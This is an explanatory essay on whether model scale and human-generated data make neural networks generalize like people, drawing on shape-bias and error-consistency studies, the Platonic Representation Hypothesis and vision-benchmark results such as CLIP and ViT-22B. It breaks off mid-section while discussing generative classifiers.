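# Whether scale and human-generated data make model generalization more human-like

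## What it means for a model to generalize like a human

Generalization is what a learner does on cases outside its training data. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. For example, it may learn to recognize cats from labelled photographs and then label new photographs. A child who has seen a few cats can likewise recognize the next one. The network and the child may have learned different things even if both label every ordinary cat correctly.

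In nearly all photographs of cats, cat shape and cat fur occur together. A learner that relies on shape and one that relies on texture will both label these photographs correctly, so the photographs don't determine which feature makes something a cat. If an image instead fills the outline of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, the first learner will label it "cat" and the second will label it "elephant". People and models may likewise label this image differently, even if they agreed on every earlier one.

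Researchers disagree about whether such differences shrink with scale (more parameters, training data or training compute) and with human-generated data (text, captions, labels and judgments). Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people use "human-like generalization" to mean at least three different things.

### Inductive bias, unfamiliar inputs and shortcuts

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. For a network, this includes the architecture, the training procedure and any earlier training. For a person, it includes the structure of the visual system and years of handling objects and walking around them. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without one would have no basis for any answer about the elephant-skinned cat.

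The same problem arises without images. The training set in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* fits two rules, one based on counting and one on hierarchical structure, and a model can learn either. Strings of brackets illustrate the difference. A learner that sees `(())` marked as good and `(()` marked as bad might infer that a good string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or that every bracket must pair with another in the proper order. The rules disagree on `())(`, which has equal numbers of each but doesn't pair them properly. Further training on strings where the rules agree will not distinguish between them, however many strings are added.

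Test cases of this kind are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. Sketches, silhouettes and heavily blurred images are OOD for a model trained only on clear colour photographs. Whether an image is OOD always depends on the training set, so a sketch stops being OOD once the training data contain plenty of sketches. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD test cases that a learner answers correctly, so it requires cases that have a correct answer. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, describe OOD test images as having a true category but differing from the training images in some of their statistics.

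A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Fur is a shortcut if it helps a model recognize cats in the training photographs but not in line drawings. The usual way of testing a model does not expose shortcuts, because developers split one large set of photographs into a part for training and a part for testing. Fur goes with cats in both parts, so a model that relies on fur alone can get a perfect score. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as much of the reason the field has moved towards out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

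Calling fur a shortcut is a contestable judgment, though. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack_M_Davis, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out the view that training gives no priority to the features people happen to notice. On this view, a model may learn any pattern that predicts the label, including fine texture that people never see. A fur detector then correctly solves the problem its developers posed, which was not the one they had in mind.

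Researchers use images like the elephant-skinned cat to measure whether a learner favors shape or texture. They create a "cue conflict" by giving a picture of one object the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. If a model labels 100 such images and gives the shape's name for 60, the texture's name for 20 and another name for 20, its shape bias is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A model that gave the shape's name for three images, the texture's name for one and an irrelevant name for 96 would also score 75%, so the figure means little without the number of shape and texture decisions behind it. Shape bias measures preference rather than skill, because nothing about an elephant-skinned cat makes "cat" the true answer. To calculate accuracy on these images, researchers have to choose one cue as correct, and they generally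 choose shape.

### Equal accuracy, the same errors, the same extension

In the weakest sense, a model is human-like if it gets as many test cases right as people do. In a stronger sense, it also gets the same cases wrong. In a still stronger sense, which is closest to what "generalizing like a human" suggests, a model and people who are given the same new example extend it to the same further cases.

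A person and a model can be equally accurate without making the same errors. Suppose each labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and the person's five mistakes are on different pictures from the model's five. They still agree on 90 pictures, because both are right on those. Geirhos and colleagues use this case to warn against reading raw agreement as similarity, since two parties who are both usually right will agree most of the time, however they choose their labels.

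A person and a model can make the same errors and still generalize differently from new evidence. Suppose both make the same five mistakes on a test of object names. Both then see one photograph of an unfamiliar object, a tall jug of blue glass, labelled with an invented name. The person may apply the name to jugs of any colour, and the model to anything made of blue glass. The test didn't rule this out, because it covered only names both had already learned. A fixed set of test items measures the outcome of past learning, so measuring how a person or model generalizes from new evidence takes a separate experiment.

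A difference in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a difference in how two systems generalize. A person looking through fog will be much less accurate than one looking in clear light, yet both may well extend a jug's name to the same things. A model's low score can likewise come from poor input or too little practice rather than from generalizing differently from people.

Any of the three can also be called "behavioural alignment", which is how closely a model's responses match people's on the same inputs. The term does not refer to whether the model's goals match people's.

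### Measuring shared errors

Error consistency is the extent to which two decision-makers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between two raters.

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two deciders are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the share one would expect if their errors had nothing to do with each other. With accuracies *p* and *q*, the chance of both being right is *pq* and the chance of both being wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so

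$$\text{chance agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means the two agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

If a person is correct on 80% of items and a model on 90%, by chance they would both be right on 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, that is 6 percentage points above chance out of a possible 26, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. The 80% figure can overstate how similar they are, because most of the agreement follows from both being good at the task.

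This pair cannot reach a kappa of 1, because the person gets 20 of the 100 items wrong and the model gets 10 wrong. Even if all ten of the model's errors are among the person's twenty, the model still gets ten items right that the person gets wrong. Agreement can therefore be at most 90%, and kappa at most 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. A kappa of 0.23 looks better against 0.62 than against 1, but it is still well under half of what the two accuracies allow.

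The ceiling falls quickly as the model pulls ahead of a person who stays at 80%:

| Model's accuracy | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A model that is more accurate than people cannot match their errors perfectly, and a flawless model has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. Scale usually raises accuracy, so if a larger model has a lower kappa with people than a smaller one, it may have become less like them, or it may simply have stopped making mistakes that they still make. Kappa therefore has to be interpreted alongside the accuracies of both the model and the people. It should also be compared with the kappa between one person and another, since people do not match each other perfectly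 either.

Overlap in errors is hard to measure on very easy tests. If a person and a model are each right 99% of the time on 160 images, each makes one or two errors, and a single image can change the result from no overlap to complete overlap. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask for test items on which nobody is either perfect or guessing. Distorted images meet that condition, and a benchmark of them uses OOD accuracy, shape bias and error consistency together.

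Kappa also has limits that no choice of images can remove. It scores each answer only as right or wrong, so if a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the model mistakes it for a teapot, kappa counts an agreement. Even identical answers can come from different procedures. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list by quite different steps but always return it in the same order. The paper concludes that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. A kappa near zero, on items where both the person and the model make a fair number of mistakes, is therefore strong evidence against a shared strategy, while a high kappa means only that they might share one.

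### Why the distinction matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. One common approach trains a model to reproduce people's judgments of a system's answers or actions, then uses the model in their place. The model may be an excellent substitute on familiar cases, but on unfamiliar ones its judgments depend on its inductive bias and may differ from people's, just as the fur detector disagrees with the person about the elephant-skinned cat.

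*Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds a reason to expect those unfamiliar cases to come up. Suppose that a model judges actions correctly virtually all the time on natural inputs, and that another system then searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one the model scores highest. The search looks for extremes rather than sampling natural inputs, and an action can score extremely well because it is very good or because the model misjudges it badly. Those rare misjudgments matter more as the system searches harder.

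Wei Dai and a commenter called gallabytes discussed the effect of scale in the comments under that post in 2024. Wei Dai had argued that image models rely too heavily on fine, pixel-level detail, which suggested to him that their inductive bias differs from the human one. gallabytes replied that this stops being true at scale. Wei Dai wondered whether scale itself had caused the change, or whether engineers had deliberately corrected the mismatch while also making the models bigger. gallabytes answered that a vision model's inductive bias does not precisely match the human one, so its mistakes differ, but that the two grow more similar as both scale up, as one should expect of any learner that is roughly Bayesian (revises its beliefs in proportion to the evidence).

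Wei Dai granted that both would make fewer mistakes on the kind of data they had learned from. He then asked, "But do they also generalize out of training distribution more similarly? If so, why?"

His question concerns the difference between equal accuracy and the stronger senses of generalizing like a human. Two learners who both approach 100% accuracy on familiar pictures will agree on nearly all of them, even if one goes by shape and the other by fur. More data can also make a model more human-like without changing its preferences. If the training set includes enough oddly textured cats labeled "cat", the model will classify such cats correctly, but its inductive bias will still determine how it handles cases the new data leave open.

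In a reply on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, gallabytes guessed that neither a vision model nor a human visual system generalizes well outside the training distribution, and that both fall back on features they have already learned, rather than defending convergence there. People cope with new domains, gallabytes suggested, by reflecting in language, experimenting and telling each other what they found. The conjecture is not tested in the thread, but it matters for how to set up a comparison, since a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second may generalize quite differently from one who has an afternoon to think about it.

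Wei Dai's concern was partly about timing. By his count, the mismatch between models and humans over shape and texture took a decade or two to narrow. He wrote that if the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society learn slightly wrong values because their inductive bias differs from ours, solving the problem ten years later may not matter much.

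## Why scale and human data might, or might not, make generalization human-like

### Two learners with different priors

In predicting that people and vision models would grow more alike, gallabytes reasoned that both are roughly Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each example then multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that example. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a network's inductive bias as a prior over the functions it might learn. Networks don't literally perform Bayes' calculation, but the comparison helps show what more data can and can't do.

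Suppose two learners weigh a hypothesis against a single rival. The first gives the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Each example favours the hypothesis 2:1, so ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The first learner's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, and the second's rise from 1:9 to about 114:1.

| Examples seen | Learner starting at 0.9 | Learner starting at 0.1 |
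|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.640 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |

The learners now agree for most practical purposes. But their odds still differ by the original factor of 81, so one gives the rival about 80 times as much probability as the other does.

If the hypothesis and its rival fit every training example equally well, each example leaves the odds unchanged, so the learners' probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however much data they see. Ordinary photographs of cats, for instance, fit the rule that cats are defined by their shape as well as they fit the rule that cats are defined by their fur.

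More data therefore removes differences only on questions that the data bear on. Quantity can still help, because a large enough collection contains unusual items. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a cat whose shape and texture suggest different animals, a million photographs will contain about ten of them. Adding other kinds of data, such as sketches, statues and toys, is a more efficient way to cover more questions. The prior determines how the model answers questions that the data still don't bear on.

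The number of parameters doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects the prior, because adding parameters changes which functions a network can represent and which ones training tends to find. This might make the prior more human-like or less so, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect either.

Changing the prior can greatly affect how a model generalizes. Teney and colleagues took the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and replaced some of its fixed mathematical functions with ones tuned for a particular task. They then froze those functions and trained new models from scratch. One task was to copy sequences of 16 to 20 symbols after training on sequences of 2 to 10. A standard transformer failed completely beyond its training lengths. An existing change to how the model tracks position helped, and tuning that version helped further but didn't solve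 the problem, even though the tuning had used sequences of up to 15 symbols. Designs tuned for one such algorithmic task mostly didn't help with the others, while the gains on language were smaller but carried over well between language datasets. If different tasks favour different biases, improving performance doesn't by itself lead every learner to the same bias.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

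In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument for convergence. They propose that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are all approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and sufficiently capable networks recover that world from either.

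The hypothesis concerns representations, the lists of numbers into which a network turns its inputs. Huh and colleagues compare networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. They gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's nearest neighbours. If four of the ten pictures nearest to a lighthouse picture also have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the overlap for that item is 0.4. The alignment score is the average overlap across all items. Language models that predicted text better had higher alignment scores with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

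Three arguments support the idea that this should continue with scale:

- Every added task rules out representations that can't support it, so fewer remain as the number of tasks grows.
- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it.
- Networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size. Without it, larger networks might diverge, because they can fit the same data in more ways.

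Huh and colleagues also work through an idealized case in which convergence follows mathematically. The world consists of separate events, and every sensor records them without losing information. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

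$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is their pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often they occur together than by chance. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as expected by chance, the value is log 8 both for a network that sees and hears them and for one that reads about them. Both networks therefore learn the same similarities.

Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they gave language models more detailed captions, the models' alignment with vision models rose, as one would expect if missing information limits alignment. They also say that their argument covers only systems that do many tasks, since a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. They add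 that some convergence may come from developers trying to build human-like systems.

The highest alignment between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open how to interpret it. Later researchers repeated the analysis with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with those settings, so 0.16 is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

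Even if all networks converged on one representation, they might not generalize like people. People would have to share that representation, which Huh and colleagues think is plausible because brains also have to find structure in images and sounds. People and networks would also have to use it in the same way. A network could place the elephant-skinned cat midway between cats and elephants, as a person might, and still call it an elephant. The argument from simplicity supports human-likeness even less. What is simple for a network may not be simple for a person, so a preference for simple fits could make networks more alike without making them more like people.

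### What converges, and when

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score when each representation contains many numbers relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, so their scores can rise for these reasons alone.

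To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions and reran the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best match. They counted only similarity above a high percentile of the shuffled scores. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among inputs. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

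*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on these links also rose with capability after the correction. When the shared links also had to match closely in length, agreement fell and the trend flattened. The same happened with nearest neighbours.

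If this pattern extends to people, it would only partly support human-like generalization. A person and a model might agree that a blue glass jug is most closely related to other jugs, but disagree about how broadly to apply its name.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make a mathematical case for convergence. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear transformation plus a constant shift turns one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from rescaling. A task counts as hard if no network of the given design can solve it without using many of a layer's units. They prove that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers. They therefore think convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably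 inevitable.

This argument depends heavily on the "minimal" condition. When two adjacent layers are weakly aligned, the guaranteed share of matching units is the number of units the task requires divided by the layer's width. If the task requires 80 units, that share is 80% for a layer of 100 and 8% for a layer of 1,000. Widening a network without giving it a harder task therefore weakens the guarantee. The theorems also compare networks on the task's own inputs, so they don't establish what happens on unfamiliar ones.

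This suggests that the breadth of training may matter more than the size of the model. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports a similar view with a different theorem, under which convergence depends mainly on whether the training tasks together cover the structure underlying the data. If they do, convergence can occur even in systems with limited energy or computation.

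Alignment also depends on the inputs researchers use to measure it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that one can hardly expect meaningful alignment on inputs far outside the training distribution. Some systems for detecting such inputs rely on this lack of alignment. The expected lack of alignment also makes it harder to answer Wei Dai's question with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because he asked about exactly those inputs.

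*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but raises a philosophical objection to the inference that they are representing a single underlying reality. The models may instead rely on the same spurious correlations. For example, if every network relied on fur to recognize cats, they would all converge on a shortcut.

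Models with similar representations may also use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could tell from the model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

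Usama and Chang mainly used uncorrected CKA, so the high scores are hard to interpret. In one control, randomly initialized models scored 0.864 with each other while trained models scored 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity came from architecture. The drop between early and late layers is harder to dismiss, because a transformer's layers usually have the same width, so differences in width probably don't explain the drop.

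Brain-scan evidence on model size has a similar problem. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, mostly by fitting a linear map from a model's activity to a person's. They judge that the studies support the hypothesis overall, since larger models generally predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. Another found near-maximal alignment in models trained on only 100 million words. Neither result fits easily with the idea that models keep getting more brain-like as they scale.

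### Pretraining as a source of inductive bias

The arguments above mostly treat the prior as something the learner brings to its data, but pretraining can also create a prior for what the model learns next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains this through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems and gets better at learning new ones. In each problem, the network sees a few examples and has to extend them to further cases. If the correct answers always follow shape, the network should approach the next problem with a shape bias. If the researchers change the answers so that they always follow colour, the same network should acquire a colour bias.

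One form of meta-learning looks for initial parameter values that let a model generalize well after a little further training. Griffiths and colleagues compare these values to a Bayesian prior. In-context learning instead keeps the parameters fixed and supplies the new examples in the prompt. On the Bayesian interpretation, the parameters encode a distribution over tasks, and the prompt indicates which task the model faces. Suppose nine in ten of the naming problems in a model's training data extend a name to objects of the same shape, and the rest extend it to objects of the same material. A model that learned these frequencies would start a new naming problem with a probability of 0.9 on shape, then adjust it based on the examples in the prompt.

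Human-generated data could thus affect how a model generalizes even to cases the data doesn't cover. Text records how people have extended words, rules and categories, so learning to predict it gives a model practice at continuing patterns as people do. The model might then apply the preferences it learned this way to a completely new word.

Two experiments show that networks can acquire biases this way. Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to train a small network to infer and combine rules in invented languages. People don't follow such rules perfectly, and Griffiths and colleagues report that meta-trained networks capture the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) transferred a prior from a Bayesian model to a network by training the network on formal languages drawn from that model. The network could then learn new formal languages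 from a few examples.

Griffiths and colleagues apply these results to an old debate about whether the mind must work by manipulating symbols. People can combine known ideas in new ways, produce unlimited new sentences and learn from little data, and many researchers took these abilities as evidence for symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the abilities no longer settle the debate, because networks now show versions of all of them. They don't claim that networks have the same inductive biases as people, and they say that clear gaps remain.

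The experiments by Lake and Baroni and by McCoy and Griffiths show that a standard network can acquire a much more human-like bias than it starts with. In both cases, though, the researchers designed the practice problems to produce that bias, so these experiments don't show whether ordinary text does the same. Experiments on grammar test one part of that question.

### Predicting human learners without learning like them

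A model that predicts what human learners write doesn't have to learn as they do. An experienced teacher can predict that a young child will say a tall, thin glass holds more water than a short, wide one, without sharing the child's bias. A language model may likewise store human biases as facts about writers and use them to predict what those writers would say, while different biases shape its own parameter updates.

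A model could generalize a name as people do when prompted, but differently after fine-tuning. If developers describe the blue glass jug in a prompt, give it an invented name and ask what else has that name, the model may answer "other jugs", because people who write about naming things would. If they then fine-tune the same model on labelled photographs of the jug, it might apply the name to blue glass bowls.

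Pretraining influences fine-tuning because it supplies the parameters from which fine-tuning starts. But meta-learning that searches for good starting parameters rewards a network for how well it generalizes after further updates, while ordinary pretraining rewards it for predicting the next word, which includes continuing patterns within a document. Human-like biases should therefore show up more reliably in in-context learning than in fine-tuning. Griffiths and colleagues likewise describe the two forms of meta-learning as changing the biases of "two different kinds of learning".

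In the 2020 post *Learning the prior*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to work around the mismatch between network and human priors. The method would search for written background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict known cases. People would then use that knowledge to judge some of the new cases, and a network would learn to imitate their judgments. The network would have to generalize only from those new cases to others of the same kind, so its own prior would matter less. The proposal assumes that what can be learned from a huge dataset can be put into a form people can use, and that people can still judge whether the written knowledge is plausible when it is far too long for one person to read.

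Anthropic's 2026 account of AI assistants as personas gives pretraining itself a larger role. On this account, a model learns from human text to portray many different characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The account rests on the assumptions that this character explains most of what the assistant does, and that further training shifts the model among characters it has already learned rather than building something new. If so, a model fine-tuned on a few examples of some behaviour should extend it much as a reader would, by inferring what sort of person behaves that way. Experiments on narrow fine-tuning bear on this prediction. Even if the account is right about character, it may not hold for what a model learns about ordinary objects such as jugs.

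### What the need for more data implies

Large language models train on trillions of words. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs about 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer than one trillion. They report that language models trained on similar amounts are less capable. A learner with a suitable prior needs less evidence to reach the same conclusion. In the two-learner example, the learner that starts at 0.1 always needs a little over six more examples to be as confident as the learner that starts at 0.9. The large gap in training data therefore suggests that people and networks begin with very different biases.

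One reply is that people and models start learning language from different points, which a word count doesn't capture. Evolution shaped the human brain over many generations, and children also see, touch and move around the things that words refer to. Pretraining may provide some of what people get from evolution and early childhood, as well as teaching the model language. On this view, one should compare a person with a model after pretraining, when the model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

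This makes the total amount of data less informative, but it doesn't show that the resulting biases match people's. Pretraining on trillions of words could produce a fast learner that generalizes differently from a person. A second reply is that architecture alone doesn't fix how much data a network needs, as the small meta-trained networks suggest. But their efficiency came from practice problems that researchers had selected, and Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained on child-scale inputs don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. The data gap is therefore good evidence that untrained networks and people have different biases, but much weaker evidence about a pretrained model learning from a prompt.

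### Predictions that separate the views

Researchers can use unfamiliar kinds of input to test whether models resemble people beyond the training data. If people and models agree only because they have seen evidence on the same questions, their different priors should lead them to respond differently to a new kind of distortion, even when both are nearly perfect on ordinary images. If capable models share a representation of the world with people, they should make similar choices on the new images too. The test inputs must be rare in training as well as strange to look at, because web-scale data may already cover many of the classic distortions.

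Teaching a model something new tests whether human data has changed its biases or only its knowledge of people. The argument from in-context learning predicts that a model will generalize from a new example as people do when the example is in the prompt. If the model only represents human biases as facts about authors, it may generalize in a less human-like way when it learns the same example through parameter updates. The persona account predicts that generalization from fine-tuning will remain human-like, at least where the new evidence is about character.

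To test the effect of model size, researchers have to keep the training data fixed while they add parameters. Bayesian updating gives no reason to expect the larger models to become more human-like, since they receive no new evidence. If the capacity and simplicity arguments are right, larger models will become more like each other, but they will become more like people only if the same things are simple for networks and people. Researchers can also keep model size fixed and broaden the data, which should help most on the questions that the added data address. They can't separate these explanations by comparing a small old model with a large new one, because the new model usually has both more parameters and broader training data.

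## Whether people and models misclassify the same distorted images

Most of the evidence on whether people and models fail on the same images comes from one benchmark, model-vs-human, which Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in total. On each trial, they saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The short exposure and the noise leave the brain little time for slower feedback processing, a kind of processing the tested networks don't have. People might well do better with more time. Several people saw exactly the same images, so researchers can compare a person's mistakes with another person's as well as with a model's.

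The benchmark has 17 datasets. Five each contain one type of altered image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of a painting, or cue-conflict images like the elephant-skinned cat. The other twelve apply distortions such as blur, noise, low contrast, rotation or false colours, most of them at several strengths. Geirhos and colleagues chose all 17 to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They may not be out-of-distribution for web-scale models.

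The study tested 52 models. Twenty-four were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks are an older design that processes an image by combining information from small patches. The other models differed in architecture, training objective or amount of training data, which went up to 940 million images.

### Accuracy caught up before error patterns did

By 2021 the best models matched or beat people on most of the datasets. In a later study of the same benchmark, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) reported that people get 72% of the images right on average and have an error consistency of 0.43 with each other. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got 56% right. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images got 73%, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, got 83%. Geirhos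 and colleagues found that adding training data improved accuracy more than any advance in architecture did.

No model had an error consistency with people above 0.28. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), more accurate models made more human-like errors, almost without exception, but this pattern did not hold on the other twelve.

The split matches a difference in accuracy, with people doing better than the models on the five datasets and models overtaking people on the twelve. The maximum possible kappa falls as a model's accuracy rises further above people's, so some of the split would appear even if the models used the same strategy on all 17 datasets.

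The ceiling can't fully explain Noisy Student's low error consistency of 0.169, though. Noisy Student was right 83% of the time and people 72%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.69. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over many conditions, and the ceiling is lower on the easy ones, but 0.169 is still far below it. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.165 with only 43% of the images right, so Noisy Student's accuracy was nearly twice as high but its error consistency with people was almost the same.

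Models did share errors with each other. Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.74 on sketches between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different convolutional designs trained on ImageNet. Between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on pictures in altered styles, it was only 0.44. The gap was much larger on edge drawings (0.68 against 0.10) and almost vanished on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). They explain that every network flexible enough can learn the same shortcuts from a dataset. If so, models can agree more with each other without becoming more like people. Philosophers have raised this worry about spurious correlations against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

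Changing the training procedure can also change a network's errors, without extra data. Adversarial training adds small changes to each training image, chosen to fool the network, and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with increasing amounts of adversarial training. As the amount increased, the networks became more human-like on two of the benchmark's measures. Error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240, and shape bias rose at every step. But accuracy on the distorted images fell from 55% to 50%, and rotating the images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop.

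### Why CLIP stood out

Of the models tested, CLIP made the most human-like errors. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, rather than to assign images to fixed categories. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short phrase for each category and picking the closest. It got 71% of the images right, close to the human average, and had an error consistency of 0.281.

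CLIP differed from the standard networks in its data, labels, training objective and architecture (a vision transformer). Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences mattered.

They first considered the amount of data. Noisy Student had seen about as many images as CLIP, yet its errors were among the least human-like in the study, so a large dataset isn't enough. They note, however, that another model had generated many of Noisy Student's labels, whereas CLIP's came from the web. This weakens the comparison as a test of quantity, and human-written text may be what made CLIP's errors more human-like.

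Geirhos and colleagues next looked at label quality. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, and CLIP never had to learn from them. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels, once with CLIP's top choice for each image and once with its full set of probabilities. Neither version did much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on any measure. This rules out mislabelled photographs as the main problem. It is much weaker evidence about captions, because the new labels still only sorted images into ImageNet's categories, while a caption can also describe what an object is doing, what it's made of and what is around it.

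The third test, of the loss, used a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50. It did surprisingly badly on nearly all the distorted images, so the loss alone isn't enough either. Since this version also learned from captioned web images, the result counts against the simple claim that human text makes vision human-like. The architecture and the loss seemed to work only in combination, and none of the tests separated the effect of that combination from that of CLIP's captions and its 400 million images. Explaining CLIP's results would require training one model with its architecture and loss on far fewer images, and another on CLIP's images with category labels in place of text.

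### A very large model and a generative one

Two results from 2023 seemed to show how to make computer vision more human-like, the first by using a larger model. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer called ViT-22B on about 4 billion images, then fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet at different resolutions. One version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. Many earlier models scored 20 to 30%, and people average 96%.

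ViT-22B also set records on the benchmark's other measures, though no single version held them all. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate on distorted images, the 384-pixel version had the highest shape bias and came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version had the most human-like errors. The 384-pixel version closed most of the gap with humans in shape bias, but its error consistency was 0.26, slightly below the much smaller CLIP's score in 2021.

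The second result is from *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, where Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) classified pictures differently, using models that generate images from text, including Google's Imagen. They added noise to a test picture and had the model reconstruct it several times, each time with a prompt that named one of the categories, such as "A bad photo of a [category]". They took the category that gave the best reconstruction as the model's answer.

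An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns the probability of a label *y* given an image *x*. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given the label and then applies Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

If all the categories are equally likely beforehand, it picks the one under which the picture is most probable.

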